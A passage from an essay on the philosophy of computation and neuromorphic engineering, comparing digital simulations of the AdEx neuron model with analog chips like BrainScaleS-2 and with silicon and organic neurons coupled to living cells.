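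Suppose each memory cell stores a 1 as a charged capacitor and a 0 as an empty one. When the modelled voltage rises by 4 nanovolts from −64 millivolts, the number of charged capacitors jumps from 4 to 26, and at −32 millivolts it is 3. So neither the total charge nor the charge on any one cell varies in step with the voltage. Changing a single cell can shift the modelled voltage from −64 millivolts to −64.000008, −32, +64 or about −10²¹ millivolts, depending on the cell. On BrainScaleS-2, by contrast, a given small charge shifts the membrane capacitor's voltage by the same amount every time.

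### An argument from measurable properties

In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, the philosopher Johannes Brinz (2026) uses this difference to distinguish simulating something from duplicating it. Brinz defines a simulation as a system whose measurable properties map onto the states of a model of its target. A duplicate must meet stricter conditions, which depend on the model someone uses to describe the target. It must have the properties the model refers to, and the causal processes the model describes must drive it.

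He treats computation as a special case because people can build the same computer from different materials. A duplicate of a *computation* may therefore use any measurable property that rises and falls with the variable in the model. One of his examples is a teaching device with wooden levers, strings and pulleys. A lever's displacement gives an artificial neuron's activity, and a pulley's position gives a connection's strength. A laptop running the same network fails this test because no voltage in its memory grows by half when a neuron's activity grows by half.

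Brinz rejects a possible objection that the laptop does have a suitable property at a higher level. On this view, the 32 capacitors together have the property of representing −64, just as many molecules together have a temperature. But bodies have an order from colder to hotter whatever scale people use, and Celsius and Fahrenheit are notations for that order. He argues that memory states have no such order, because a different coding scheme can make the state that stood for the smaller number stand for the larger one.

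The first two rows of the table support his claim. Read as floating-point numbers, the first pattern is −64 and the second is −63.999996, so the first is smaller. Read as 32-bit whole numbers, they are 3,263,168,512 and 3,263,168,511, so the first is larger. Both codes are standard, and the same processor uses both.

Brinz's condition needs repair before it can separate the analog chip from the processor. He requires changes in equal proportion and says that temperature scales preserve ratios, but Celsius and Fahrenheit preserve only the ratios between differences. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. The scaling convention for BrainScaleS-2 also has an offset. With a factor of 10 and an offset of 1.1 volts, when a cell's voltage halves from −70 to −35 millivolts, the chip's voltage rises from 400 to 750 millivolts. Read literally,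 Brinz's condition would exclude this chip along with the laptop. If it requires only proportional differences, the chip's membrane voltage meets it and the floating-point code still does not.

### Which cells affect which

Brinz adds that even if representing a number were a measurable property, a digital simulation would still have the wrong causal structure. His model of a neural network requires artificial neurons to interact locally with the synapses next to them. In the computer, the memory cells for two connected neurons interact no more directly than the cells for two unconnected ones, because all of them exchange signals with the same processor.

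He is right about the route the signals take, but a technician can still find out from the machine which modelled neurons are connected. If the technician overwrites one neuron's voltage with a value above threshold, the numbers for the neurons it connects to will soon change, and the numbers for the others will not. The connection exists in the running machine as a dependence that this intervention reveals, although no wire runs between the two neurons' memory cells.

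A strict requirement of direct contact would also count against much of BrainScaleS-2. Its neurons send their spikes through a shared router, and stored addresses determine which synapses respond. Its six-bit synaptic strengths have the same problem as the floating-point voltage, because going from 31 to 32 changes 011111 to 100000, flipping all six bits. Brinz's own candidates for duplicating neural computations are chips with memristors, components whose electrical resistance can itself serve as the strength of a synapse.

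*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* also discusses the idea that a simulation contains virtual neurons with virtual voltages, which a user measures by reading out the numbers. Brinz doubts that the calculations determine what such virtual objects would be. The same program could simulate a forest fire with virtual trees or an epidemic with virtual patients. This is a good reason not to attribute virtual neurons to the computer, but the same objection applies to the analog spring circuit, because its voltages could equally represent a sliding block or an electrical resonator.

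### What the arithmetic circuits settle

The strongest reply to the argument about order is that the machine's circuits turn each memory state into another in only certain ways.

If the program sends the floating-point patterns for −64 and +32 to the processor's floating-point adder, the output is the pattern for −32. The whole-number adder, given the same two patterns, outputs a pattern that represents 75,497,472 in the whole-number code. Read as a floating-point number, that output would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁶, not −32. Someone who reads the memory in the wrong code will therefore mispredict the machine's next state. During the AdEx update, the program sends the voltage to the floating-point circuits, so the floating-point order is the one that affects what happens.

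Mathematics can say how tightly the circuits constrain the code. Consider a register of $n$ bits whose adder and multiplier both keep only the lowest $n$ bits of their results, so that they work with whole numbers modulo $2^n$. An observer wants to rename the patterns, calling $x$ by the new name $f(x)$, in such a way that the adder still adds and the multiplier still multiplies. Every number is a sum of 1s, so the adder requires

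$$f(x) = kx, \qquad k = f(1)$$

Any odd $k$ gives a one-to-one renaming of this kind. A four-bit register allows eight of them, and a 32-bit register allows more than two billion. Only one of them also works for the multiplier. Since 1 × 1 = 1, the observer needs $k \times k = k$. An odd number has an inverse modulo $2^n$, so the observer can cancel one $k$ on each side, which leaves $k = 1$, and every value keeps its original name.

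For example, let $k$ be 3 in a four-bit register. The numbers 2, 3 and 6 get the new names 6, 9 and 2 (since 18 leaves 2 on division by 16). The multiplier turns 2 and 3 into 6, so under the new names it turns 6 and 9 into 2. But 6 × 9 is 54, which leaves 6 on division by 16, not 2.

A similar argument covers ordinary floating-point numbers. Only one pattern leaves every number unchanged when the circuit multiplies by it, so that pattern must represent 1. Adding 1 to itself gives the pattern for 2, adding 1 again gives 3, and so on. The pattern that gives 1 when doubled must represent ½. The rest can be reached from whole numbers by repeated doubling or halving and a change of sign.

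An engineer can even build a meter for a stored number. Suppose a register holds whole numbers from 0 upward. A ladder of resistors can combine the voltages of its cells, giving each cell twice the weight of the one below, to produce a single voltage proportional to the number. BrainScaleS-2 contains converters that do a similar job when they set the neurons' parameters. Brinz could object that the engineer chose which cell gets the largest weight. That is true, but with a different order of weights, the reading for a sum would not always equal the sum of the readings. The adder combines bit patterns as laying match sticks end to end combines lengths. If the readings are to add in the same way whenever the register does not overflow, the reading for 7 has to be seven times the reading for 1, and the engineer can choose only the unit.

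So Brinz is right that the memory cells alone have no order from smaller to larger. An order appears only in the cells together with the circuits that process them. Temperature is partly similar, because the order from colder to hotter also appears in how bodies affect each other, with heat flowing from the hotter to the colder. But heat flows that way between any two bodies that touch, while the order of the bit patterns depends on the adder, and another adder on the same processor may use the opposite order.

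### Piccinini's mechanisms

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini had already based a general account of computation on this kind of consideration. In *Computing Mechanisms* (2007), he says that a computing mechanism has the function of generating strings of digits from other strings by a general rule. A *digit* here is a physical state or component, and it need not represent anything. The way the mechanism processes states determines which are digits of the same type. It processes states of the same type alike, and states of different types differently where its outputs require that.

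Voltages are continuous, so people could group them in any number of ways. Piccinini points to the components to explain why one grouping is privileged. Memory cells settle only at voltages near two values, and small deviations from either don't affect the gates that follow. A switching cell passes through the voltages in between, but the machine's parts are synchronized so that no other part uses its value during that time. A technician could find both voltage ranges by varying a gate's input slightly and noting where its output changes.

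The wiring determines the order of the digits. To add two four-bit numbers, a circuit adds the first pair of bits, passes any carry to the second pair, and continues to the fourth. Someone who had never heard of binary numbers could follow the carries and discover which cell comes first. The circuit would also produce the right sum for any pair of inputs, so unlike Putnam's rock, it meets Chalmers's demand that the rule hold for states that never come up in a given run.

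Piccinini's account gives less support to the claim that the analog chip computes, because he treats "so called analog computers" as a borderline case and leaves open whether they compute. On his view, a digital processor running AdEx is clearly a computer, but a silicon neuron whose voltage obeys the same equation may not be. This reverses the usual suspicion that the digital machine is the one that computes only relative to an observer.

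A follower of Searle would object to the word "function". Piccinini stays neutral about what functions are, and for artifacts he relies on the ones that engineers ascribe. If a processor's function is simply what people want from it, then what it computes depends on an observer again. But the technician who found the voltage ranges and followed the carries did not need to know what anybody wanted. Function matters when we say that a machine has made a *mistake*. An adder with a broken carry line gets its sums wrong, even though the circuit as it stands follows some other rule perfectly.

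Bishop and Nasuto object that the mechanism only narrows the set of systems that count as performing a computation. They argue that those systems still share an abstract type, and that someone has to say which systems belong to it. The same is true of objects with a mass of one kilogram, yet a balance can show that an object does not belong to that type.

### Swapping the 0s and 1s

In Block's example, a gate puts out 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. It computes AND if 5 volts counts as 1, and OR if the other voltage does. Bishop and Nasuto credit this *AND/OR problem* to Spencer, Roesch and colleagues' *Abstract Platforms of Computation* (2013), which uses the example of a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. People may read 5 volts in a flip-flop as a 1, but neither this reading nor the number stored in a row of eight flip-flops is intrinsic to the circuit. Spencer and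 colleagues nevertheless allow that every computing platform has "intrinsic dynamics", on which people place constraints.

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst defends the mechanistic account while granting most of this. In *Individuation Without Representation* (2016), he accepts that nothing in the gate makes it AND rather than OR. But suppose the same machine also contains the gate's mirror image, which outputs 0 volts only if both inputs are at 0. An engineer can tell the two gates apart by their voltages without knowing which is the AND gate. Dewhurst concludes that the physical pattern determines the computation, and that the logical interpretation comes afterwards.

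He sees that this may imply that no two machines ever perform the same computation, since no two are physically identical, which would be a serious drawback. Removing the units from the AdEx equations showed what a chip and a cell can share despite their different voltages, and something similar works for gates. Ma and Kanai look for properties that survive every relabelling that preserves a system's structure, as a triangle keeps its angles when the axes of the graph are swapped. The gate has three wires, and an observer can choose which voltage counts as 1 on each. The eight possible readings make the gate AND, OR, NAND, NOR or one of four less familiar functions. In all eight, one combination of inputs gives a different output from the other three. No reading makes the gate XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, because XOR gives 1 for two of the four combinations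 and 0 for the other two.

In the usual code for negative whole numbers, swapping every 0 and 1 in a register turns $x$ into $-x-1$. For example, 0101 stands for 5 and 1010 for −6. Someone who reads a processor's adder this way will see it turn −3 and −4 into −6, where others see it turn 2 and 3 into 5. The circuit is still adding correctly under this reading, because the low voltage on its carry input now counts as a carry of 1, and −3 − 4 + 1 = −6.

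The swap is therefore an affine map with a factor of −1, the same operation as reversing the sign of an analog voltage and shifting its zero. A physiologist can reverse the sign by exchanging the two leads of a voltmeter. The resting value of Brette and Gerstner's cell then reads +70.6 millivolts instead of −70.6, the threshold reads +50.4, and spikes point downward. If the physiologist also reverses the sign of every current, the AdEx equations still hold with a slope of −2 millivolts. The first dimensionless group is still −10.1, since (70.6 − 50.4)/(−2) = −10.1, and the other groups are also unchanged. As with Dewhurst's pair of gates, anyone can tell a silicon neuron that spikes upward from one that spikes downward when they are side by side, but people choose which direction counts as positive.

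The comparison is less favourable to digital machines when it comes to how voltages are grouped into digits. Dewhurst discusses a gate devised by Shagrir that responds to three ranges of voltage: below 2.5 volts, from 2.5 to 5, and above 5. Its output is in the top range if both inputs are, in the bottom range if both inputs are, and otherwise in the middle. If the top range counts as 1 and the other two as 0, the gate computes AND. If the middle range also counts as 1, it computes OR. The change from AND to OR comes from moving the boundary between 0 and 1, without swapping the labels.

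Dewhurst answers that the device has three types of digit and that both two-valued descriptions leave something out. According to him, Piccinini concedes that the gate performs several computations at once and lets the context decide which one matters. Philosophers who find neither answer satisfying often say that computation depends on what the states represent, and *teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* proposes a way to avoid that conclusion without relying on the mechanistic approach as it stands. Dewhurst's answer seems sufficient for the question about observers. An engineer may ignore the third input range, just as a user of BrainScaleS-2 may ignore the chip's temperature, but that range still measurably affects the output. In an analog neuron, every difference in membrane voltage affects the leak, so there are no such boundaries to draw.

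### The binary point and the scale factor

Programmers also use *fixed-point* numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed place for the binary point, the counterpart of the decimal point. In a 16-bit register, the pattern 1100000000000000 stands for −64 with eight bits after the point, −128 with seven, and −4 with twelve. The adder works the same way in each case.

The programmer chooses where to put the binary point, as an analog operator chooses a scale, to balance range against precision. With eight bits after the point, the register covers about −128 to +128 millivolts in steps of 4 microvolts. Moving the point left would give finer steps but a smaller range, which a spike might exceed.

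The observer's choice of scale is also restricted in the same way on the digital processor and on BrainScaleS-2. When the digital program multiplies a voltage by a conductance to get a current, it has to shift the product so that the binary point ends up where the current's code has it. The shift is still right if an observer reads every voltage and every current as twice as large, but not if the observer doubles only the voltages. On BrainScaleS-2, the voltage factor and the conductance factor together determine the current factor.

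This also limits what the theorem about renaming proves. The theorem rules out renaming all the numbers in the machine by a single rule, but an observer may still use separate rules for voltages, currents and conductances, provided they fit together. This amounts to choosing units. Changing units does not change the input to the exponential, because the program first calculates $(V-V_T)/\Delta_T$, which has the same value in any unit of voltage. For the resting cell, the processor divides −20.2 by 2 and gets −10.1, the same quantity that is a ratio of voltages on the chip.

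### Difference in kind, difference in degree

An observer thus has about the same freedom with both machines, and can choose a unit, a zero and a sign for each quantity within limits that the hardware imposes. A technician without the documentation could decode the chip by finding the two capacitors and measuring their currents. Decoding the processor would take more work, because the technician would have to find the voltage ranges, the order of the bits, the arithmetic circuits that the program uses and the order in which it uses them. But the difference in this respect is one of degree, since the extra steps are discoveries about the processor and a wrong guess at any of them leads to wrong predictions.

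The processor's physical organisation differs in kind from the chip's, and the difference is even clearer in timing than in voltage. An operator can halt the processor for an hour after it has stored −63.8996, and the simulation will then resume from that value. BrainScaleS-2 has a membrane time constant of 9.4 microseconds when it models this cell, so its capacitor cannot hold a voltage through such a pause. On the chip, the adaptation and membrane time constants are durations that an oscilloscope can record, and their ratio is 15.4. In the program, both are stored numbers, and their ratio appears in the number of steps the variables take to settle, about 94 for the membrane and 1,440 for adaptation. A step in which the neuron spikes may take longer than one in which it rests, so no affine map is guaranteed to convert the processor's time into the cell's, and the conversion has to use the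 program's count of steps.

That count is as physical as the transistor that supplies the exponential conversion on the Zurich chips, and it does not depend on an observer. A defender of analog chips can therefore claim that only the analog chip contains a quantity that, like a membrane voltage, changes continuously under the currents it helps to control. But this difference does not show that the processor follows the AdEx update rule only because somebody reads its memory that way. If an engineer changed the stored slope from 2 to 4 millivolts, the processor would send its spikes at different times, even to a motor that nobody was watching.

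## A silicon neuron connected to living tissue

A living neuron wired to a processor would respond to the processor's spikes much as a motor does, whether or not anyone was watching. When a chip runs alone, its users can convert its volts into a cell's millivolts after the run. If the chip drives a cell, an amplifier must make the conversion while both are running, and the cell receives whatever current the amplifier puts out. That seems to turn the scaling convention into a physical fact. A defender of analog chips might hope that this doesn't also happen with a digital simulation.

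### One volt beside a tenth of a volt

*A silicon neuron* (1991), by Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas, describes an analog circuit that imitates the separate ion currents that produce a spike. AdEx replaces those currents with a single exponential term. Mahowald and Douglas argued that silicon could imitate them efficiently because silicon devices and biological membranes conduct current in physically similar ways. Their circuit runs in real time, so its users don't need to convert between circuit time and biological time.

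*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* reproduces a figure in which Mahowald and Douglas compare the circuit's response to an injected current with that of a neuron from the cortex. The traces look much alike, but the vertical scale bar represents 1 volt for the silicon neuron and 100 millivolts for the living one. In the figure, this tenfold difference affects only the scale at which the traces are drawn.

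To connect a silicon neuron to a living one, an engineer would have to put an electrode into the cell and build electronics to carry signals in both directions. The amplifier that reads the cell must draw almost no current, because drawing current would change the voltage being measured. It must also multiply that voltage by about ten and shift it into the circuit's range. In the other direction, the electronics must divide the circuit's voltage by ten, calculate the current a synapse would pass, and send that current through the electrode.

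Suppose the cell has a capacitance of 100 picofarads and a leak of 10 nanosiemens. The engineer imitates a 1-nanosiemens electrical synapse, which passes a current proportional to the voltage difference between two neurons. Each silicon spike is 1 volt and lasts a millisecond. If the engineer divides the silicon voltage by ten, a spike drives about 100 picoamperes into the cell and raises its voltage by 0.9 millivolts. If the engineer forgets to divide, the current is ten times as large and the cell's voltage rises by 9.5 millivolts. A cell resting 5 millivolts below its firing threshold would then fire at every silicon spike instead of staying silent.

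### The gain as a cause

The argument from coupling starts from cases like this. A wrong scale factor in an amplifier makes the cell fire when it should not, and correcting the factor later does not undo that, whereas a reader misled by a wrong factor on a graph can correct it later. So in a coupled system the scale factor is one of the causes of what happens.

A simple model shows exactly what the coupling fixes. Let $v$ be the cell's displacement from rest and $u$ the circuit's, both below threshold and with the same time constant $\tau$:

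$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = -v + A\,u, \qquad \tau\frac{du}{dt} = -u + B\,v$$

$A$ and $B$ each combine the amplifier's gain in one direction with the strength of the synapse. If $B$ is 5 and $A$ is 0.05, a steady rise of 1 millivolt in the cell lifts the circuit by 5 millivolts, which lifts the cell by another 0.25 millivolts. The product $AB$, here 0.25, is the *loop gain*. If the loop gain is below 1, a disturbance dies away. If the engineer sets the gain of the amplifier that reads the cell five times too high, the loop gain becomes 1.25. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, any upward disturbance grows by a factor of 2.7 about every 85 milliseconds until the neurons fire.

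An observer cannot fix this by relabelling the circuit's voltages. Someone who reads every voltage as twice as large has to halve $A$ and double $B$, which leaves their product, the loop gain, unchanged. The loop gain is dimensionless, like the ratio of two time constants on BrainScaleS-2.

The same algebra limits the argument. An engineer could build the silicon neuron to run at fifteen times the cell's voltages instead of ten and reset the amplifiers to match, and the cell would receive exactly the same current. Coupling therefore fixes the chip's scale only relative to the amplifiers between chip and cell. A chip on a bench has no such amplifiers, so the mere ability to drive a cell does not settle which cell its voltages stand for.

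A follower of Searle could also point out that someone chose the gain for a purpose, and Lerchner objects that an interpreter has to calibrate such converters. That is true of how the amplifier got its setting. But someone also chose the gear ratio of a bicycle, and the chain still turns the wheel at that ratio after everyone has forgotten why. This argument has no bearing on the label, because current entering a cell can make it fire without representing anything.

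### Solid-state neurons fitted to rat cells

An implant that replaced damaged neurons would need the right scale in hardware. In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) had such implants in mind when they modelled neurons from the rat hippocampus and from the part of the brain stem that controls breathing. The brain stem neurons help to coordinate breathing with the heartbeat, and the researchers hoped that a device responding to the body in the same way might treat heart failure.

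Their circuit imitates each type of ion channel separately. One part of the channel circuit turns the current on as the membrane voltage rises, another turns it off after a delay, and the difference between them flows onto the membrane capacitor. Before fitting the circuit's equations to a recorded cell, they converted the recording with

$$V_{\text{chip}} = 12.414\,V_{\text{cell}} + 1241.4\ \text{millivolts}$$

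which sends −100 millivolts to zero and +45 millivolts to 1.8 volts. The odd-looking factor is simply the chip's supply voltage divided by the 145 millivolts that they allowed for the cell.

That choice affected the circuit's design. A real channel opens over a range of voltages, and the width of that range varies by channel type. In the basic silicon circuit, the manufacturing process sets this width at about 71 millivolts for every channel, which is 5.8 millivolts in the cell after dividing by 12.414. A different factor would change all the widths together, so it could not make one channel open more abruptly than another. Abu-Hassan and colleagues had to add transistors instead, summing up to nine copies of the circuit with different thresholds. This widens the range but can't narrow it. One gate in their fitted hippocampal neuron has a width of only 13 millivolts on the chip's scale, so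 it would need some further change to the hardware.

The researchers injected 60 different currents into each cell and recorded its response. Each current lasted ten seconds and mixed sudden steps with chaotic oscillations. They adjusted the parameters until the circuit's equations fit just under a second of one recording, then used the equations to predict the cell's later response and its responses to other currents. The predicted voltages matched the recorded ones by 94 to 95.5 percent in the reported examples.

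This figure overstates the model's accuracy, because it measures the average error against the full 145-millivolt range and a neuron spends little of its time spiking. For a cell that fires ten times a second, with triangular spikes 100 millivolts high and 2 milliseconds wide, a prediction that was perfect between spikes but left out every spike would still score about 94 percent. Their other measure compares the timing of spikes, with 100 percent for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On that measure, the hippocampal model scored 29 and 43 percent and the respiratory model 71 and 56 percent. Some of the mismatch may come from random fluctuations in the cells, which shift the timing of their spikes.

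The published comparisons between cells and chip are also indirect. Abu-Hassan and colleagues compared the living cells with the circuit's equations, which a computer integrated in Python. Separately, they compared the equations with a chip that had three types of channel. They recorded the chip's voltage, estimated its settings from the recording, and recovered the best-determined ones to within 4 percent. This is good evidence that the equations describe the silicon. But no current passed between chip and tissue, so the factor of 12.414 remained a data-processing step.

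The fit gave a factor for injected current of 1.6 for the hippocampal cell, 7.8 for the respiratory one and 39.5 for a standard mathematical model of a third kind of neuron. To check the last figure, Abu-Hassan and colleagues estimated it from the voltage factor and the cell's surface area and got 44. Their calculation includes the voltage offset, which should not affect a current, but leaving it out still gives 43. In an implant, electronics would have to multiply the current by this factor, and a patient's heart might depend on this being done correctly.

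### Spikes at the cell's own voltage

Some engineers have tried to do without the amplifier. In 2025, UMass Amherst announced an artificial neuron that operates at 0.1 volts, about the amplitude of a biological spike. Jun Yao, who led the work, said earlier artificial neurons used ten times as much voltage. His group makes its devices with protein nanowires, fine conducting threads from the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens*.

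The group built on its earlier paper, *Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors*, which described components whose resistance depends on the voltage across them. The resistance drops sharply at a certain voltage and rises again when the voltage falls close to zero. *Self-sustained green neuromorphic interfaces* reports an average switching voltage of 65 millivolts across 117 devices, with a standard deviation of 14 millivolts. The current needed was as low as 0.1 to 10 nanoamperes, comparable to the current through a membrane during a spike.

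A direct connection also has a gain, which happens to be one. If a neuron on an ordinary chip switches at too high a voltage, an engineer can adjust its amplifier. A direct connection has no amplifier to adjust, so a device that switches at 79 millivolts needs 14 millivolts more from the cell than the average device does.

Matching the voltage may matter less than the announcement suggests. Most neurons pass on their spikes by releasing a chemical that opens channels in the next cell, and the size of the resulting current depends on those channels. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* mentions an artificial synapse that Keene and colleagues made in 2020 by joining an organic device to dopamine-producing cells. In that synapse, the quantity that has to match is the concentration of a chemical, not a voltage. Also, an electrode outside a neuron picks up only a small fraction of the 100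 millivolts inside it.

Refractor describes a test in which the UMass group connected its neuron to beating human heart cells and recorded how the cells' activity changed in response to the drug norepinephrine. The signal went from the cells to the device.

Mark Hersam's team at Northwestern University sent signals the other way. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Printed Neurons Communicate with Living Brain Cells* (2026), the team printed artificial neurons from inks containing flakes of molybdenum disulfide and graphene. When colleagues applied the devices' spikes to slices of mouse cerebellum, neurons in the slices responded. Hersam said that earlier artificial neurons made of organic materials had spiked too slowly, and those made of metal oxides too fast. BrainScaleS-2 would also be far too fast, because its spikes last only about a microsecond. That is about a thousandth as long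 as a living neuron's spike, and the same current applied for a thousandth of the time moves a cell's voltage about a thousandth as far. An amplifier could compensate only with an enormous current, and it could not slow the chip down.

The Northwestern experiment is good evidence about the shape and timing of the device's output, but weaker evidence about its dynamics, because a signal generator replaying a recording of the same spikes would presumably have triggered the same response. To show that a device reacts as a neuron does, an experimenter also has to let the tissue act on it. Timothée Levi, an expert on artificial neurons who was not part of the team, told Live Science that researchers can control living neurons "for a short time but not yet for a long time" (*Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells*).

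An artificial heart cell provides the clearest evidence that gain matters. In *An organic artificial cardiomyocyte*, Gao, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a circuit from organic transistors that produces the long electrical pulse of a heart muscle cell, lasting about 300 milliseconds. The circuit's voltage swings by about 0.4 volts, roughly three times as much as a living cell's. Its membrane capacitor is 1 microfarad, and the standard stimulus is 10 microamperes for 20 milliseconds. A living heart cell with a capacitance of 100 picofarads could not supply this stimulus, because the charge that raises its voltage by 100 millivolts would raise the artificial cell's by only 0.01 millivolts.

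Gao and colleagues grew human heart cells on a transistor and let the cells' voltage control it. Together with a resistor, the transistor amplifies each pulse and inverts it, because the next stage of the circuit needs a downward signal. People choose which direction counts as positive on a voltmeter, but in this circuit an upward pulse instead of a downward one would push the next stage the wrong way.

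The artificial cell then fired in step with the living ones. Control experiments confirmed that the size of the amplified signal strongly affects the shape of the artificial pulse, as the argument from coupling predicts. But the connection ran only one way, from a recording of the living cells to the artificial cell. Gao and colleagues leave two-way coupling to future work.

### A digital computer in the loop

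By the early 1990s, researchers had already used digital computers to connect living and artificial neurons in both directions. In this technique, the *dynamic clamp*, an electrode measures a cell's membrane voltage, a computer calculates the current that a modelled channel or synapse would pass at that voltage, and an amplifier injects that current into the cell. The cycle repeats rapidly. *The dynamic clamp comes of age*, by Prinz, Abbott and Marder, reviews how physiologists use the technique to add artificial conductances to living neurons and to build circuits out of real and modelled ones. In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, Renaud-LeMasson, Marder and colleagues ran model neurons on a digital signal processing board and connected them in real time to a biological network.

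Converters link the computer's numbers to the cell. Suppose a living neuron is at −60 millivolts and the computer must provide an inhibitory synapse with a conductance of 5 nanosiemens, which pulls the voltage towards −70 millivolts. An amplifier multiplies the cell's voltage by ten, and a converter turns the result into a whole number, one count for every 0.305 millivolts. The program multiplies the count by a stored factor to recover the cell's voltage. The table shows what happens if the programmer forgets that the amplifier multiplies the voltage by ten.

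| Stage | Correct factor | Gain forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Cell's voltage | −60 mV | −60 mV |
| After the amplifier | −600 mV | −600 mV |
| Converter's count | −1,966 | −1,966 |
| Voltage used by the program | −60 mV | −600 mV |
| Calculated current out of the cell | 50 pA | −2,650 pA |

If the factor is wrong, the inhibitory synapse drives a strong current into the cell and excites it. The factor is a number in a program, but a wrong value affects the cell just as the engineer's missing voltage divider did.

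Studies using the technique have also had to fit the scale to the cell. In *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs*, physiologists used a digital circuit to inject synaptic currents into retinal cells 40,000 times a second. Because the same current changes the voltage of some cells more than others, they multiplied the excitatory and inhibitory conductances for each cell by the same factor, adjusting it until the voltage changes resembled those that light produces. Without a cell attached, they would have had no basis for choosing the factor.

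The modelled neuron can also be part of a two-way circuit. *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends* describes pairs in which a living neuron and a modelled one inhibited each other. The computer updated the current every 100 microseconds. When either neuron spiked, the program calculated a conductance that rose and fell smoothly, and multiplied it by the difference between the receiving neuron's voltage and −70 millivolts. In one pair, one synapse was fifteen times as strong as the other. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* notes that such experiments usually involve only one or a few living neurons, because each needs an electrode inside it.

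So once a digital or analog system is coupled to the tissue, we can no longer choose its scale afterwards. The designer of either system can still choose how it represents the voltage internally. A programmer may store the voltage as a floating-point or fixed-point number, as long as the converters receive the right counts, just as an engineer may run a silicon neuron at ten or fifteen times the cell's voltage, as long as the amplifiers match. The argument from coupling therefore cannot favour analog chips by itself.

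A dynamic clamp even narrows the difference in timing between a program and a silicon neuron. A program running alone can be paused, but in a dynamic clamp each step has to take a fixed number of microseconds. If the processor stopped for an hour, the amplifier might keep injecting the last current it had received while the cell continued to change. Time in the program therefore has to match time in the cell, as it does in Mahowald and Douglas's circuit.

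### What remains different inside the two devices

The digital loop still updates the injected current in steps. *Complex excitability and “flipping” of granule cells*, a 2026 study of neurons with artificial channels, used a converter card running at 33 kilohertz. At 10 kilohertz, the current stays constant for 100 microseconds at a time. During the upstroke of a spike, the membrane voltage can rise by 200 millivolts per millisecond, so it can change by 20 millivolts before the computer responds.

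A large artificial conductance can even make the loop unstable. Leaving aside the cell's own channels and any delay in the calculation, each step multiplies the distance between the cell's voltage and the value that the conductance pulls it towards by

$$1 - \frac{g\,\Delta t}{C}$$

where $g$ is the conductance, $\Delta t$ the length of the step and $C$ the cell's capacitance. For 5 nanosiemens, 100 picofarads and 100 microseconds, the factor is 0.995, and the voltage approaches its target smoothly. Above 2 microsiemens, it is below −1, so the voltage overshoots by more at every step. A real resistor of the same conductance would only pull the voltage to its target faster. But this is a difference of degree. At 40 kilohertz the limit rises to 8 microsiemens, and analog amplifiers have delays of their own.

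Power consumption differs too. Abu-Hassan and colleagues put their respiratory neuron's consumption at 139 nanowatts, which they call a billion times less than that of an equivalent digital implementation. The digital version would then use 139 watts, as much as a desktop computer, so the comparison is probably a poor guide to the power needs of the smallest digital circuit that could do the job.

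Digital and analog neurons differ in kind at the point where the signal leaves the device. No part of a processor's memory has a voltage that follows the modelled membrane's, so a digital neuron always needs a converter to act on a cell. An analog neuron with suitable voltages and currents could, in principle, exchange charge with a cell through a plain resistor. Few existing circuits could do this. Mahowald and Douglas's circuit would need amplifiers, and Gao and colleagues' artificial heart cell is too large a load for a living cell.

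Even with amplifiers on both devices, a technician could tell them apart by intervening just before the amplifier that drives the cell. In a simple silicon neuron, this amplifier can read the membrane capacitor directly, and holding that capacitor at a fixed voltage stops the spikes, as on BrainScaleS-2. Holding the digital converter's output at the same voltage does not stop the program from calculating further spikes, because its next step depends on the numbers in memory. The converter's output is like BrainScaleS-2's monitoring pin in this respect. The living cell would receive the same steady signal in both cases.

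## The simplified equation: what the chip shares with a real neuron

Fixing the voltage across a silicon neuron's membrane capacitor stops its spikes, just as fixing the voltage across a living cell's membrane does. But the cell and the circuit produce spikes in different ways. BrainScaleS-2 follows the AdEx equations, which omit most of what physiologists know about neurons, and even a perfect scaling convention would not restore what they omit. How much the chip shares with a real neuron therefore depends on how well AdEx describes the neuron.

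### What AdEx leaves out

In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of the spike in which each type of ion channel has its own current. The detailed model from which Brette and Gerstner took their AdEx parameters belongs to this family. It has five differential equations and 31 independent parameters. In the usual notation, the membrane equation of such a cell is

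$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g_l(V-E_l) - g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) - g_K\,n^4(V-E_K) - g_M\,p\,(V-E_K) + I$$

The variables $m$, $h$, $n$ and $p$ lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows its own differential equation, in which the voltage determines the value the variable approaches and how fast it does so.

A spike begins when a rising voltage increases $m$, which opens the sodium channels. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further. Within about a millisecond, $h$ falls, which shuts the sodium channels, and $n$ rises, which lets potassium out, so the voltage drops again. The slow variable $p$ controls another potassium current, which builds up over several spikes and makes the next spike harder to trigger.

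AdEx reduces all this to two equations. The share of open sodium channels follows an S-shaped curve as the voltage rises, and the lower end of that curve is almost exponential. AdEx replaces the whole curve with that exponential and assumes that the channels open instantly. If the curve has the form $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the exponential is only 5 percent too high at $x=-3$, but it is twice the true value at $x=0$ and keeps growing without limit. The reset rule replaces the variables $h$ and $n$, and the adaptation current $w$ replaces the slow potassium current.

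The simplification loses the shape of the spike, among other things. Guarino, Carannante and Destexhe (2025), in *A unified model library maps how neuromodulation reshapes the excitability landscape*, did not fit AdEx to any features of spike shape, partly because the model "is not designed to reproduce detailed spike waveforms". *Short-term plasticity influences episodic memory recall*, which uses AdEx neurons in a model of memory, gives a similar warning about the voltage just after a spike.

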